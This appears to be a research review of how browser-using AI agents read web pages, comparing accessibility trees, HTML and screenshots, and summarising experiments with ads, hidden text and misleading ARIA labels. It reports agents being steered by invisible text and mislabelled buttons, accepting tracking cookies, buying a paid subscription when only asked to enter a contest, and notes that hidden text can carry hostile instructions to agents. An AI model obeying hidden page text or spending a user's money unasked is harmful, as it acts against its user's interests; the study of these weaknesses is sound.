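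Real pages contain far more markup. Vardanyan shows a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two in the tree. Most of the HTML consists of nested boxes, styling hooks and decoration.

A more realistic page has 1,437 elements, the average for a home page in 2026 according to Search Engine Journal. The other assumptions are round numbers: 120 characters of HTML per element, a tree of 500 lines with 60 characters each, four characters per token, 900 tokens per screenshot and a page six screenfuls long.

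| Form of the page | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | 1,437 × 120 ÷ 4 | About 43,000 |
| Accessibility tree | 500 × 60 ÷ 4 | 7,500 |
| Screenshot of the first screenful | 1 × 900 | 900 |
| Screenshots of the whole page | 6 × 900 | 5,400 |

The estimate for the tree is a little below the 8,000 to 12,000 tokens that Vardanyan gives for the snapshots in his cost test. On these assumptions, one screenshot uses as many tokens as 60 lines of tree. Text therefore uses fewer tokens on a simple page, such as the short to-do list in Playwright's documentation, but a single screenshot uses fewer on a crowded shop page. However, the agent gets only one screenful for 900 tokens, while for 7,500 it gets all the text in the tree. The number of tokens per screenshot also depends on the model and the size of the image. GPT-4o is an old model, and if a model used 2,000 tokens per image, six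 screenshots would use more tokens than the tree.

The cost also grows with every step if the harness keeps old observations. Vardanyan calculates that 20 actions with a 10,000-token snapshot each would fill more than 200,000 tokens. His system keeps only the latest snapshot and short notes on earlier steps. Trimming cuts each page from about 10,000 tokens to between 500 and 1,000 for the main model, and it reduced total cost by 57% in his comparison, including the extra calls. Such savings give companies a strong incentive to trim, and a user watching the browser couldn't tell that the agent had received only a small part of the page.

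### The tree depends on the site's markup

The quality of even an untrimmed tree depends on the site's code. Besides buttons with no name, the tree can contain text in the wrong place. Vardanyan describes sites that put help text at the end of the page's code without linking it to the field it explains. The text appears beside the field on the screen but may come hundreds of lines later in the tree. Apps that draw on a canvas, such as Google Sheets, Figma and Canva, may leave much of their content out of the tree.

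The best evidence on how common such problems are comes from WebAIM, which tests the home pages of the top million websites every year. Its software analyses the DOM after scripts have run and styles have taken effect (WebAIM, 2025), so it tests the loaded page, which an agent's harness also works from. WebAIM ran the latest scan in February 2026 and published it in March, according to Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026). WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) reports an average of 56.1 detectable errors per home page, up from 51 the year before.

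The 2026 percentages in this table come from Search Engine Journal's account of the survey, and those for 2025 from WebAIM's own report.

| Problem | Home pages in 2025 | Home pages in 2026 | What a text-based agent may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image without alternative text | 55.5% | 53.1% | What the image shows |
| Form field without a label | 48.2% | 51% | What to type there |
| Empty link | 45.4% | 46.3% | Where the link leads |
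| Empty button | 29.6% | 30.6% | What the button does |
| Low-contrast text | 79.1% | 83.9% | Nothing |

Low contrast, the most common problem, can affect people and screenshot-based agents. It makes no difference to a text-based agent, because grey letters on a grey background are ordinary text in the tree. The other four problems are about as common as they were in 2025, with missing alternative text slightly less common.

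The 2026 survey shows accessibility mostly returning to its 2024 level after one better year. The share of home pages that failed the W3C's accessibility guidelines rose from 94.8% in 2025 to 95.9% in 2026, the same as in 2024. The average number of errors was slightly lower in 2026 than in 2024, when it was 56.8. Search Engine Journal, however, presents the survey as a sharp turn for the worse, just as more agents begin to depend on page structure.

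One of the quoted figures also looks wrong. Search Engine Journal quotes WebAIM as saying that the number of elements per home page grew by 22.5% in one year, to 1,437. WebAIM's 2025 report gives an average of 1,257, which makes the one-year increase 14.3%. The 22.5% figure matches the two-year increase, from 1,173 in 2024.

The table counts a page if it has just one empty button, which might only turn a carousel that nobody needs, so it doesn't show the share of pages on which an agent gets stuck. In 2025, WebAIM found errors on 4.1% of all elements, but 34.2% of form fields lacked a proper label. The harness may still help an agent identify these fields. Browser Use, for example, passes the model placeholder text (the grey hint inside an empty field), which WebAIM doesn't count as a label. An agent that also receives a screenshot may recognise a search field by the magnifying glass beside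 it.

The survey covers only home pages, but an agent is more likely to get stuck in a checkout or a booking form. Automatic tests also miss many faults. In 2025, shopping home pages averaged 71.2 errors and government ones 37.2, so an agent will probably meet worse markup when shopping for a kettle than when looking up a tax deadline.

OpenAI advises site owners that better accessibility helps Atlas understand their pages. This is sensible advice, but adding ARIA doesn't always improve accessibility. In WebAIM's 2025 data, home pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors, compared with 27 for those without it. WebAIM cautions that pages with ARIA tend to be more complex, so the attributes may not have caused the errors. But careless use can do harm, for example when an aria-label doesn't match the words on the button. The average home page also had 18 elements marked aria-hidden. Many of these are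 probably decorative icons, but any real text among them is missing from the accessibility tree.

### Which agents read beyond the viewport

AI agents differ in whether they see a page's layout. Search Engine Journal begins its article by telling site owners that agents do not see their layout, but later describes CUA, which works mainly from screenshots. Agents also differ in whether they read the whole page or only the visible part, as people do.

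Of the systems in the first table, Playwright MCP with default settings would give the model the kettle page's $29 offer at once, while CUA would have to scroll to it. Browser Use sends a picture of the first screenful along with text that may extend below it. For Claude in Chrome, Atlas, Gemini in Chrome and Comet, public documents don't make clear how much of the page the model receives. One hint is whether the agent scrolls before it mentions something low on the page.

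A harness that limits its text to the viewport, as Zhou and colleagues' environment can, also needs a rule for elements that are partly in view. A research harness on the code-hosting site OpenI builds a text tree and contains a viewport threshold of 0.6, which appears to mean that an element counts as in view only if at least 60% of it is inside the window. An agent limited in this way would miss a product box that is half in view, although a person could read the visible half.

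An agent that works only from the viewport can also start with less of the page than a person would, because the developer chooses the size of the window. An older example from Browser Use sets it to 964 by 647 pixels, which usually shows less of the page than a full-size window on an ordinary desktop monitor.

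## Controlled comparisons of text, screenshot and combined input

An agent that receives the text of the whole kettle page has the $29 offer from the start, but it still has to notice the offer and act on it, so it may not complete more tasks than an agent that receives a picture. To find out which input works better, researchers give agents the same tasks with different forms of input and count the successes.

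WebArena made controlled comparisons of input formats possible in 2023 by offering each page as HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. *VisualWebArena* tested screenshots with numbered boxes in 2024, and later studies use these formats too.

### What has to stay the same

Published scores alone can't establish which kind of input works better, because agents differ in much more than their input. *Thinking vs. Doing*, for example, lists WebArena scores of 58.1% for OpenAI's CUA, which works mainly from screenshots, and 45.7% for AgentOccam, a text-based agent running on GPT-4. But OpenAI trained CUA to operate computers, whereas GPT-4 is an older, general model, and it's unclear from the scores how much of the gap comes from that training.

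A fair test therefore uses the same model and the same instructions for each type of input. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Gemma 3 12B received the same tree and numbered screenshot with two different prompts. It completed 14.8% of 62 WebArena tasks when it had to choose an action immediately, and 23.8% when the prompt asked it to reason first. Changing the wording raised the completion rate by nine percentage points, which is more than some of the differences measured between types of input.

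The actions available to an agent also affect its results. Vardanyan had GPT-5.1 fill in a form with 28 fields, once with a tool that could fill several fields in one call and once field by field. It needed 10 calls with the tool and 38 without it. Under a limit of 30 calls, the agent would complete the form only with the tool, even though it read the page in the same way both times.

A low step limit also puts screenshot-based agents at a disadvantage, because they use up steps scrolling. The limit should be the same for every agent and high enough that agents don't run out of steps while reading the page. The test also needs a single way of judging success, which is difficult to establish.

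The actions can't always be identical, because an agent with a plain screenshot has to aim at a position instead of naming an element. Numbered boxes solve this, but the harness places them using the page's structure, so the screenshot is less purely visual.

### The same model with text or a picture

Ishmam and Marino (2026) come close to a fair test. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs based on different periods of the web, and kept the content and questions the same across designs. The 231 questions and six designs make 1,386 tasks, with 768 for training and 618 for testing. The human baseline is 97.1%.

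Three small open models with image input each worked from HTML, the accessibility tree, plain screenshots and numbered screenshots. The table gives each model's lowest and highest success rate across the six designs, averaged over three runs.

| Model | HTML | Accessibility tree | Plain screenshot | Numbered screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | 20.4–27.8% | 19.4–27.5% | 0.3–1.3% | 2.6–21.4% |
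| Qwen-3 VL 8B Thinking | 10.4–15.2% | 9.4–16.5% | 0.0–1.3% | 1.3–12.3% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 12.6–19.7% | 15.2–21.7% | 8.1–10.7% | 7.4–14.8% |

All three models did better with text on average. The poor results with plain screenshots are probably due more to the Qwen models than to screenshots, because Gemma scored 8.8% overall with the same images. Qwen's large improvement with numbered boxes may also have come from the boxes making it easier to click the right element, rather than easier to read the page.

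The screenshot results depended heavily on the design. With numbered screenshots, Qwen-3 VL 8B completed 2.6% of the tasks on the earliest design and 21.4% on the fourth, compared with 27.8% and 24.6% with HTML. Ishmam and Marino describe early pages with the search box at the bottom and long articles without a table of contents. A model that works from screenshots may have to scroll to find that search box, whereas the HTML lists it with the other elements. The early pages also tend to have simpler code.

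The fifth design matters most for present-day agents because it represents today's web, with icons instead of words on some controls, pop-up advertisements and more complicated code. Qwen-3 VL 8B had its lowest text scores on this design, 20.4% from HTML and 19.4% from the tree, compared with 14.2% from numbered screenshots. Text led by only about five or six points, whereas HTML had led numbered screenshots by roughly 25 points on the earliest design.

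The results also varied by type of site. Qwen-3 VL 8B did better from HTML than from numbered screenshots on both sites, but the gap was wider on the news site (33.6% of tasks completed versus 16.4%) than in the shop (20.8% versus 15.2%). In the shop, Gemma completed 11.7% of tasks from numbered screenshots, compared with 10.5% from HTML and 13.2% from the tree. Shop tasks often ask how products look, while news tasks depend on titles, dates and sentences. The results therefore fit the idea that text is best for exact words and pictures for appearance, although the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

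These models were small and scored low, so the size of the gap may differ in stronger ones. None of them received text and a screenshot together, so these results don't show whether an agent given both would have done better than one given either alone.

Training on a single design also made a text-only model less reliable on another. Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B, which reads only text, on accessibility trees from the earliest design. It then completed 23.0% of tasks on that design but only 9.7% on the fifth, down from 18.8% before training. When they trained it on five designs, it completed 29.7% of tasks on the sixth, which it had never seen. A text-based agent trained on one version of a shop could therefore have trouble after a redesign, even if every price and button is still in the tree.

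### Whether more of the page helps

In Ishmam and Marino's tests, each model's scores with raw HTML and with the shorter accessibility tree differed by at most three points. Much of the extra length of HTML is markup, so this is only a weak test of whether an agent benefits from receiving more of the page.

*Region4Web* (2026) provides a better one, using text alone. Its harness divides the accessibility tree into regions by purpose, such as navigation, search filters or a product listing. One small model works from the bottom of the tree up, either grouping each element with its parent or starting a new region. Another writes a short description of each region's purpose and current state.

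When the agent opens a page, its main model reads the descriptions and chooses the regions likely to be needed. It then receives those regions in full, and only a statement of what each of the others is for. While the agent stays on the page, the harness updates this digest instead of building a new one. If the digest leaves out too much, the agent can use an extra action to see the full text of every region.

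On the kettle page, the regions might be the product with its price and button, the reviews, and the refurbished kettle. An agent looking for the cheapest kettle would receive the $29 price if its model selected the refurbished kettle's region. The model would be likely to select that region if its description were "offers a refurbished version", but might not if it were "links to other products".

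The test covered all 812 WebArena tasks with a limit of 30 steps and four models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-27B. The digest cut the average observation by 43%, from 6,437 to 3,671 tokens. Success rose for all four models, but only by 2.3 percentage points on average, or about 19 of the 812 tasks.

The gains were uneven across sites. All four models did better on the shopping site, where Qwen3.5-27B rose from 22.9% to 38.6%, but the same model fell from 53.8% to 46.2% on the site for managing a shop. When *Region4Web* added the digest to two existing agent designs running on GPT-4o, overall success rose for one and fell for the other, both by less than one point. The digest still reduced token use for both.

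A smaller experiment with GPT-5.1, on a 165-task subset of WebArena, separates the effect of length from the effect of grouping. The numbers of completed tasks below are calculated from the published percentages.

| What the agent received | Average tokens per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accessibility tree | 5,410 | 80 (48.5%) |
| Tree grouped into described regions | 5,922 | 83 (50.3%) |
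| Tree shortened element by element | 4,013 | 76 (46.1%) |
| Digest of selected regions | 3,814 | 89 (53.9%) |

The two shortened versions are almost the same length, but agents completed 13 more tasks with the digest. The choice of what to remove seems to matter more than the amount removed. An element-by-element filter can keep a price but drop the heading that names the product, whereas the digest keeps or drops whole regions, so the price and heading stay together. The digest also notes that the omitted regions exist. Differences of three or four tasks could easily be due to chance, so the table doesn't show whether grouping helps when the agent receives the whole tree.

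The comparison changed more than the input. Choosing regions gives the model another chance to reason about the task, and the digest comes with the extra action for seeing the whole page, which the agent used in 38.1% of tasks. The digest may work well partly because the agent can get the rest of the page when it needs it.

*Region4Web* also tries to show that most of a page is irrelevant to a task. In Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 recorded tasks on 137 real websites, the average page has 2,473 elements, but the median number of actions on a page is six. The small number of actions is a good reason to keep the list of things to click short, but it is a poor measure of how much the agent has to read. Someone looking for the cheapest of 50 kettles may click only one, but has to compare all 50 prices first.

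Agents often failed even when they had the text they needed. *Region4Web* examined 50 failed attempts with the digest and found that the model chose a wrong action in 45, sometimes alongside another problem. The model overlooked a relevant region in five.

*Thinking vs. Doing* describes a similar trade-off between detail and length in its rich and simple versions of the accessibility tree. In its example from a shop's administration page, the rich version shows a button called "All Store Views" with the label "Scope:" before it and a note that the button opens a menu. The simple version gives only the button and its name. An agent with only that text would have to guess what the button does, but the agent in the paper also gets a numbered screenshot, which could help.

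*Thinking vs. Doing* describes the rich version as harder to optimize because it is much longer, which is a concern about training a model on long inputs. Choosing the simpler tree is a reasonable design decision, but the paper doesn't compare the two versions' success rates, so it doesn't show that simpler trees work better.

Screenshots avoid some of this trade-off because white space and borders show which price goes with which kettle without adding words. But they can leave the purpose of a group of items unclear. *Region4Web* gives the example of two similar-looking grids of cards, one offering separate products and the other showing popular reviews as a single display. An agent may need to treat each product as a separate choice but can skip the reviews as a block.

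Including more of the page therefore helps when it contains something the task needs and the model can still find it. For a shopper on a budget, the $29 offer is worth including and takes only a few tokens, but the hundred reviews around it may not be worth including unless the shopper wants to know whether the lid leaks.

### Comparisons that change the whole system

The evidence on combined input is harder to interpret because the agents also differ in other ways. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 300 tasks in Salesforce, software that companies use to manage customers and sales. Browser agents received numbered screenshots and text from the DOM, while computer-use agents received a screenshot of the whole desktop. All had up to 50 steps, but the browser agents had 19 kinds of action and the computer-use agents had 15.

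When the agents had only the task description, a browser agent running on GPT-5 had the highest score, 51.3%, and the best computer-use agent, also running on GPT-5, scored 39.0%. This is not a fair comparison, because the computer-use agent also used a second model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, to locate things on the screen. The weakest computer-use agents completed less than 3% of tasks, but they ran on small models that no browser agent used.

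Claude Sonnet 4 offers the closest match because it ran in both kinds of agent without a second model for aiming.

| Claude Sonnet 4 | Numbered screenshot and DOM text | Desktop screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Success without a demonstration | 34.7% | 27.0% |
| Success with a demonstration | 46.2% | 47.7% |
| Steps per task without a demonstration | 24.1 | 35.2 |
| Tokens per task without a demonstration | 353,000 | 458,000 |
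| Minutes per task without a demonstration | 11.3 | 8.0 |

Without help, the browser agent completed 23 more of the 300 tasks. It used slightly more tokens per step, about 14,700 compared with 13,000, but fewer overall because it took fewer steps. This saving may come from how the agents act rather than the input they receive, since some of them could carry out several actions in one step.

The browser agent's lead disappeared when both agents received a demonstration, a record of a person doing the same or a similar task. The DOM text may have helped the model learn where things were in unfamiliar software, and the demonstration gave both agents that information. The success rates with demonstrations don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300, so they probably come from a different set of tasks. The two agents can still be compared with each other, but the exact gain from demonstrations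 is uncertain.

The browser agents also had help that an ordinary user wouldn't get. Dai and colleagues extensively rewrote the part of Browser Use that reads the DOM, because the original missed some kinds of element in Salesforce and made many tasks impossible. They write that the browser agents would have done significantly worse without those changes. The desktop screenshots needed no such work. The study thus compared adapted text plus a screenshot with an unmodified screenshot, and the browser agents' lead might shrink or vanish on a site that nobody had prepared for.

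Dai and colleagues found that, even with demonstrations, the computer-use agents often failed to predict the coordinates of the target element. The agents also made planning errors, which demonstrations partly corrected. An agent that can choose a button by its number avoids the coordinate errors, but it still has to determine which button the task requires.

Vardanyan's results on WebGames (2025) are even less suitable for isolating the effect of the input. WebGames has 53 browser challenges, ranging from comparing prices to playing arcade games, and a human success rate of 95.7%. His agent completed 45 of them, or about 85%, which he compares with about 50% for earlier browser agents. The 50% is WebGames' own figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro with Browser Use, the best agent its makers tested.

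Vardanyan's agent receives a fresh accessibility tree after every action and requests a screenshot when the tree isn't enough. It can also send the screenshot to a separate vision model, which returns a list of items to click. But the agent also has its own tools, instructions and memory, and Vardanyan attributes the result to the model, tools and architecture together. Browser Use can also supply both text and screenshots, so the comparison may not be between combined input and a single kind of input.

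The score doesn't support his broader claim that architecture, rather than the model, determines whether an agent succeeds. He would have to run the same model in both systems to test that. He could measure the value of screenshots by running his agent on the same 53 challenges with only the screenshots switched off. He also founded the company that makes the agent, which is another reason to want an independent test.

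The failures are more informative about the input. Five of the eight failed challenges required fine visual judgement, such as matching colours or copying a pattern pixel by pixel. Two were arcade games that needed reactions in under a second, while the agent took three to five seconds per action. The last required precise control of the cursor's speed. The agent could request a picture in all eight, but a picture couldn't make it react faster, and the model still had to judge small visual differences accurately.

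## Experiments that change labels, ads and hidden text

Researchers can test which words or shapes on a page led an agent to click where it did, which a success rate doesn't show, by editing one thing, such as a button's label, and running the same agent on the same task again. If its clicks change, the edited part probably reached the model and affected its choice. If they don't, the agent may not have received that part of the page, or it may have received it but based its choice on something else.

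### A copy of an Austrian news site

In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) used this method on advertisements. They built a working copy of the website of the Tiroler Tageszeitung, an Austrian newspaper, including its articles, login and subscription checkout. The copy contained banners, animated images, a video, cookie notices, paywalls and carousels (slides shown one after another in the same space). The ten tasks included taking out a digital subscription, looking for coupon codes, summarising sports news and entering a prize draw.

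GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did the tasks through version 0.1.41 of Browser Use with its default settings. Each model attempted each task ten times, starting from the home page in a fresh session, for a total of 300 runs. Follow-up tests on edited pages also had ten runs per model. In June 2025 the team ran some of the tests on OpenAI's Operator, a screenshot-based agent. Browser Use logged every action, but Operator didn't provide a full log, so a person wrote down what it did.

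In early trials, the models often refused to continue to payment unless the prompt included card details, so the team added an invented user's password and card number to the relevant prompts. The study is therefore better evidence of where agents click than of how readily they spend money.

### Drawn buttons, real buttons and hidden words

Four of the tasks could lead to a subscription. Visitors to the home page could subscribe through a strip labelled "Order Now" at the bottom of the window, a "Subscribe" link in the header, or a banner on each side of the page. In 120 runs, the three models on Browser Use clicked the strip 79 times and the header link 40 times. In the remaining run, Gemini went straight to the subscription page's address. Operator clicked the header link in all 30 of its runs and declined to enter the prize draw. No agent clicked a side banner.

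Nitu and colleagues then removed the strip, and every agent used the header link in every run. Next they edited the side banners, each of which was an image inside a link. In one version they drew an "Order Now" button into the image, and in another they drew a full sentence inviting the reader to click. Neither version got any clicks. They then placed a real HTML button over the image, and in further versions they added text people wouldn't see that described the banner as clickable.

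| Change to the side banners | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button drawn into the image | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Real button over the image | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Text in an invented attribute, data-llm-description | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not tested |
| Text in aria-label or aria-description | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Not tested |
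| Hidden text with the role "presentation" | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Not tested |
| Off-screen text with aria-hidden | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Not tested |
| Off-screen text without aria-hidden | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Not tested |

The real button probably worked because the harness could list it. A button drawn into an image has no entry of its own in the DOM or the accessibility tree. The link around the image has an entry, but it includes no words about subscriptions unless the image has alternative text. The header link, by contrast, appears as "Subscribe".

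Off-screen text got clicks 29 times out of 30, compared with 19 out of 30 for the real button. The hidden text also described what the banner offered, so the wording may explain some or all of the difference. Putting the same description on a visible button would show how much.

The original banners also had the ARIA role "banner", which is unusual for an ad because it means the header area of a site. If the team put this role on the link itself, the browser would have listed the link as a region of the page. These banners may have been harder to recognise as links than ordinary image ads.

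### Why no click doesn't mean no perception

Nitu and colleagues conclude that a drawn button doesn't signal to a DOM-focused agent that it can click. They also describe purely visual ads as invisible to such agents, but their results don't support this stronger claim.

In the video test described below, GPT-4o once read a coupon code that appeared for two seconds, when the page had no text version of it. A model can't read words in a video from the DOM, so Browser Use must have been sending it screenshots. The three models were therefore probably hybrid agents, and the drawn "Order Now" was probably in their input too. They may have seen it and chosen the link called "Subscribe" instead.

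The hidden-text results also support a distinction between text an agent ignores and text it never receives. Gemini clicked the banner in all ten runs when the words were in aria-label, but never when they were in data-llm-description. The simplest explanation is that Browser Use passed on aria-label and dropped the invented attribute. Claude ran on the same harness with the same settings, so it presumably received the aria-label text too, but it never clicked. That was more likely a choice than a result of missing input. Missing input probably does explain the lack of clicks with data-llm-description.

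Operator is the clearest case because it works from screenshots, so it must have received an image of the drawn button. It ignored that button, but it also ignored the real button over the banner and the "Order Now" strip, both visible. It didn't need any of the three, because the header link led to the same place. The paper acknowledges that Operator should, in theory, recognise buttons that exist only as pixels.

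To test whether the agents perceived the banner, the team could have removed the header link, leaving the banner as the only way to subscribe, or asked each agent what the banner offered. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show what people would do on the same page. A person who wants a subscription might well click "Subscribe" in the header and ignore the ads, especially since eye-tracking studies have found that people tend to overlook banners.

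Ten runs also leave a lot of room for chance. An agent that clicked the drawn button a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of never clicking it in ten runs (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). But the rise from 0 of 30 to 19 of 30 across the three models is far too large to be luck, so adding a real button clearly changed what they did.

### Scrolling and satisficing

Nitu and colleagues describe the agents as satisficing, which means stopping at the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. To test this, they put the only banner offering a combined digital and print subscription one window's height below the fold. None of the agents reported it, and each settled for a digital-only subscription or some other promotion.

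How bad this is depends on what the agent had to find, and the paper's account of the scrolling test doesn't give the prompt. A digital-only offer is a good answer to a request for any digital subscription, but it is wrong for one of the ten tasks, which asks for deals that combine a digital subscription with something else.

Claude's results depended heavily on the prompt. When the team asked for any available discount codes, Claude found the same banner in 8 of 10 runs, while Gemini found it once and GPT-4o never did. In one run, GPT-4o mentioned the correct banner in its reasoning but gave a worse offer as its answer. It had evidently read the banner, so at least that failure was not due to scrolling.

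A harder test put a coupon on the tenth page of an endless feed, where even an agent with the full DOM has to scroll. The agents were asked for a discount code for the shop Tiroler Markt, but none of them reached that page.

| Scrolls per run in the endless feed | Mean | Most | Fewest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7 | 3 | 0 |

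These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that the agents never scroll beyond two viewports. If each scroll moved the page by one viewport, Claude's longest run went well past that. The claim could still be true if each scroll covered less than a viewport, or if Claude divided its scrolls among several pages. But the paper counts scrolls rather than measuring how far down the page an agent went, so it doesn't establish a two-viewport limit. Its advice that advertisers must place important offers within that distance is therefore less well supported than it sounds.

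Some agents in the endless-feed test reported that they couldn't find the code. The paper also counts this as satisficing, but giving up is a different kind of failure from presenting an inferior offer as the answer. A user who knows the agent gave up can look further or ask it to keep going, but has no particular reason to doubt an offer presented as the answer.

Claude was also the most thorough of the three in the ordinary search for coupons. Over ten runs, it mentioned seven different promotions, while GPT-4o and Gemini mentioned four each. Only Claude also reported ads from other pages of the site.

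Satisficing doesn't explain all of the agents' choices, either. The checkout offered three subscriptions, Basic, Plus and Plus XL, and several prompts left the choice to the agent. Claude took Basic in 24 of 30 subscriptions and GPT-4o in 13 of 23. Gemini, which scrolled least, took the Plus XL level in 20 of 27. Two of those 20 were combined print and digital packages, the most expensive on the site, which Gemini could reach only through a separate page. An agent that always accepted the first adequate option wouldn't open another page to buy a more expensive subscription.

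### Videos, carousels and browser pop-ups

Tests with moving ads show that what an agent sees can depend heavily on when it looks. Nitu and colleagues used a 12-second video in which a coupon code appeared for two seconds. The agents found the code in only one of 30 runs on Browser Use, when GPT-4o happened to stay on the page long enough. A single screenshot taken at a random moment would catch the code one time in six, or about five times in 30 runs. The agents did worse, perhaps because they captured the page early and then moved on.

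Operator failed in every run, for a different reason. No frame of the video contained both the shop's name and the code, so an agent had to connect information from separate frames, which a person watching the video would do easily.

Claude found the coupon code on the carousel's third slide in all ten runs, but only because it took so long over each decision that the slide had time to appear. The faster models left before then. A faster version of Claude might have scored worse even if it reasoned just as well. Operator also found the code every time, by using the carousel's controls to move to the slide. This is good evidence that a screenshot-based agent can read and operate an ad when the task gives it a reason to.

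In the main tests, all the models on Browser Use read an animated banner correctly, but this was also luck. The agents were slow to start up, so the animation had time to finish. Nothing in their reasoning suggested that they knew to wait.

When the team added hidden text that described the video, every model on Browser Use took its answer from the text and ignored the video. This solves the timing problem, but the answer is only as accurate as the description. If the shop changed the code in the video but not in the hidden text, these agents would still get the old code, while people watching the video would see the new one. Hidden text doesn't appear in screenshots, so it didn't help Operator.

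Requests for a visitor's location stopped the agents completely at first, because the browser displays them in its own window, outside the page, where the agents couldn't click. Browser Use got round this by approving the requests in advance, while Operator rejected them automatically. In both cases the harness, rather than the model, made a privacy decision that a person would normally make.

### Cookie notices and a costly prize draw

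In the same study, Nitu and colleagues tested how agents respond to pages that ask for consent or money. For the cookie tests, they asked the agents to summarise the main article on a site that had one of three cookie notices. Each notice had an "Accept All" button, but agents had to open a second set of controls to refuse.

| Cookie notice | GPT-4o accepted | Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted | Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted |
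|---|---|---|---|
| Strip at the bottom that visitors could ignore | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Window that blocked the page | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Window with alarming and contradictory claims | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

No agent opened the detailed settings for any of the notices. Claude and Gemini accepted tracking even when they could have read the article without responding to the notice. The manipulative version, which claimed that 97.3% of users chose full activation, deterred all three models, but its pressure was obvious, so the result may not apply to subtler designs.

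Better reasoning and planning may make agents easier to manipulate, according to *DECEPTICON* (2025), which tests agents on 100 deceptive designs on saved copies of live sites and 600 on generated sites.

The most expensive mistakes came from a prize draw. The prompt asked the agent to find any contest and sign up, and the site advertised a trip for two that visitors could win by buying a discounted subscription. GPT-4o and Claude each bought the subscription in all ten runs. Gemini bought it in seven and reported in the other three that it had found no contest.

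Nitu and colleagues see this as a failure to weigh costs against benefits. That seems broadly right, because few people would expect a request to enter a prize draw to end in a paid subscription. But a model could reasonably take a card number in the prompt as permission to spend money. In two other tasks, the same models ran into a paywall and didn't buy a subscription, even though one would have made the task easier. Running the prize-draw task without the card details, or with an instruction to check before paying, would show how much the prompt contributed.

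### When the label contradicts the screen

Most of the edits to the banners added information. A stronger test makes two sources of information disagree, so that the agent's click shows which one it followed. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes a test of this kind by Merj, a company that sells services to website owners. Merj gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels and asked agents to save a document. One agent clicked "Cancel" first in all 25 runs.

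An aria-label overrides a button's visible text in the accessibility tree, so a button that displays "Cancel" can appear there as "Save document". That is probably what happened here. An agent that looks for "Save" in the tree would reasonably pick that button, even though it is the wrong one. A screen-reader user would make the same mistake, but a sighted person would not.

Zecchini's introduction refers only to "one agent" and doesn't give its name, its model version or the other agents' scores. The agent can't have relied on screenshots alone, because it then wouldn't have received the labels. The result would be more surprising for a hybrid agent than for a text-based one, because a hybrid agent would have followed the label despite also having a picture of the word "Cancel".

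The agent made this mistake in all 25 runs, which is strong evidence that it does so reliably on this page. The runs don't show how it would behave on other pages or with other labels. The figure also counts only first clicks, and an agent that noticed the document hadn't been saved might then have tried the other button.

The result complicates a common argument for giving agents page structure, because a text-based agent has nothing to check wrong labels against. Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site* presents the tree as more reliable than a screenshot because it gives each control's role and name, whereas a vision model has to guess which pixels form a control. This is true when the labels are correct.

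Zecchini describes 100 purpose-built tests, followed by tests of several models on live pages. The testers set the task and start the session, but the agent chooses its own steps. They then check whether the intended change happened, for example whether the site saved the document, and find where the attempt went wrong. This is a better measure than the agent's own report, since an agent can claim success after clicking the wrong button.

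Merj began the work in November 2025 and saw agents change considerably as new models came out. Zecchini calls the results version-specific, because an agent may now pass a test it failed in December, and a new model may fail in new ways. This caution applies even more to the advertising study, whose models date from 2025 or earlier. Browser Use has also changed, and its default ad blocker could now interfere with the banner tests.

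One of Zecchini's two conclusions is that a large share of browser agents' failures comes from faults that accessibility work already addresses, such as bad names and missing feedback. The Cancel test fits this, but tests designed around such faults will find failures caused by them, so they can't show what share of failures on ordinary sites has the same cause. Zecchini acknowledges that agents are hard to observe outside tests.

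He also concludes that a company can find out whether agents can use its site only by testing tasks on the site itself, not from public benchmarks. Merj has an obvious commercial interest in this, but the argument is good. One misleading label can make an agent fail even if it scores well elsewhere, and the site's owner would probably never hear about it. A person who can't save a document may complain to the company, but an agent may not detect the failure, and if it does, it usually reports it only to its user.

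### How far the results apply to real pages

WebAIM's surveys of home pages have found that missing labels are common. Nobody knows how common misleading labels are, because automatic scans that detect unnamed buttons can't easily detect that a button called "Save document" cancels. In WebAIM's 2026 data, scans still found more errors on home pages with ARIA than on the generally simpler pages without it, an average of 59.1 against 42, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Text-Only Version Of Your Website Strips Out The Wrong Layer* (2026).

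Advising site owners to use ARIA to help agents, as OpenAI does for its Atlas browser, could make misleading labels more common. In *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, Roselli (2025) predicts that people trying to raise sites' search rankings will fill ARIA attributes with keywords, as they have done for decades with images' alternative text. He says he has already seen this in aria-label.

Nitu and colleagues recommend off-screen text to advertisers and claim that their design changes don't harm the experience of human users. That may be true for sighted visitors. But the version that worked for all three models lacked aria-hidden, so a screen reader would read blind visitors extra sentences about clicking on an ad. Adding aria-hidden would prevent this, but with it Claude didn't click at all and GPT-4o clicked in only three runs. Off-screen text also lets anyone who can add content to a page give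 an agent instructions, including hostile ones, without its user noticing.

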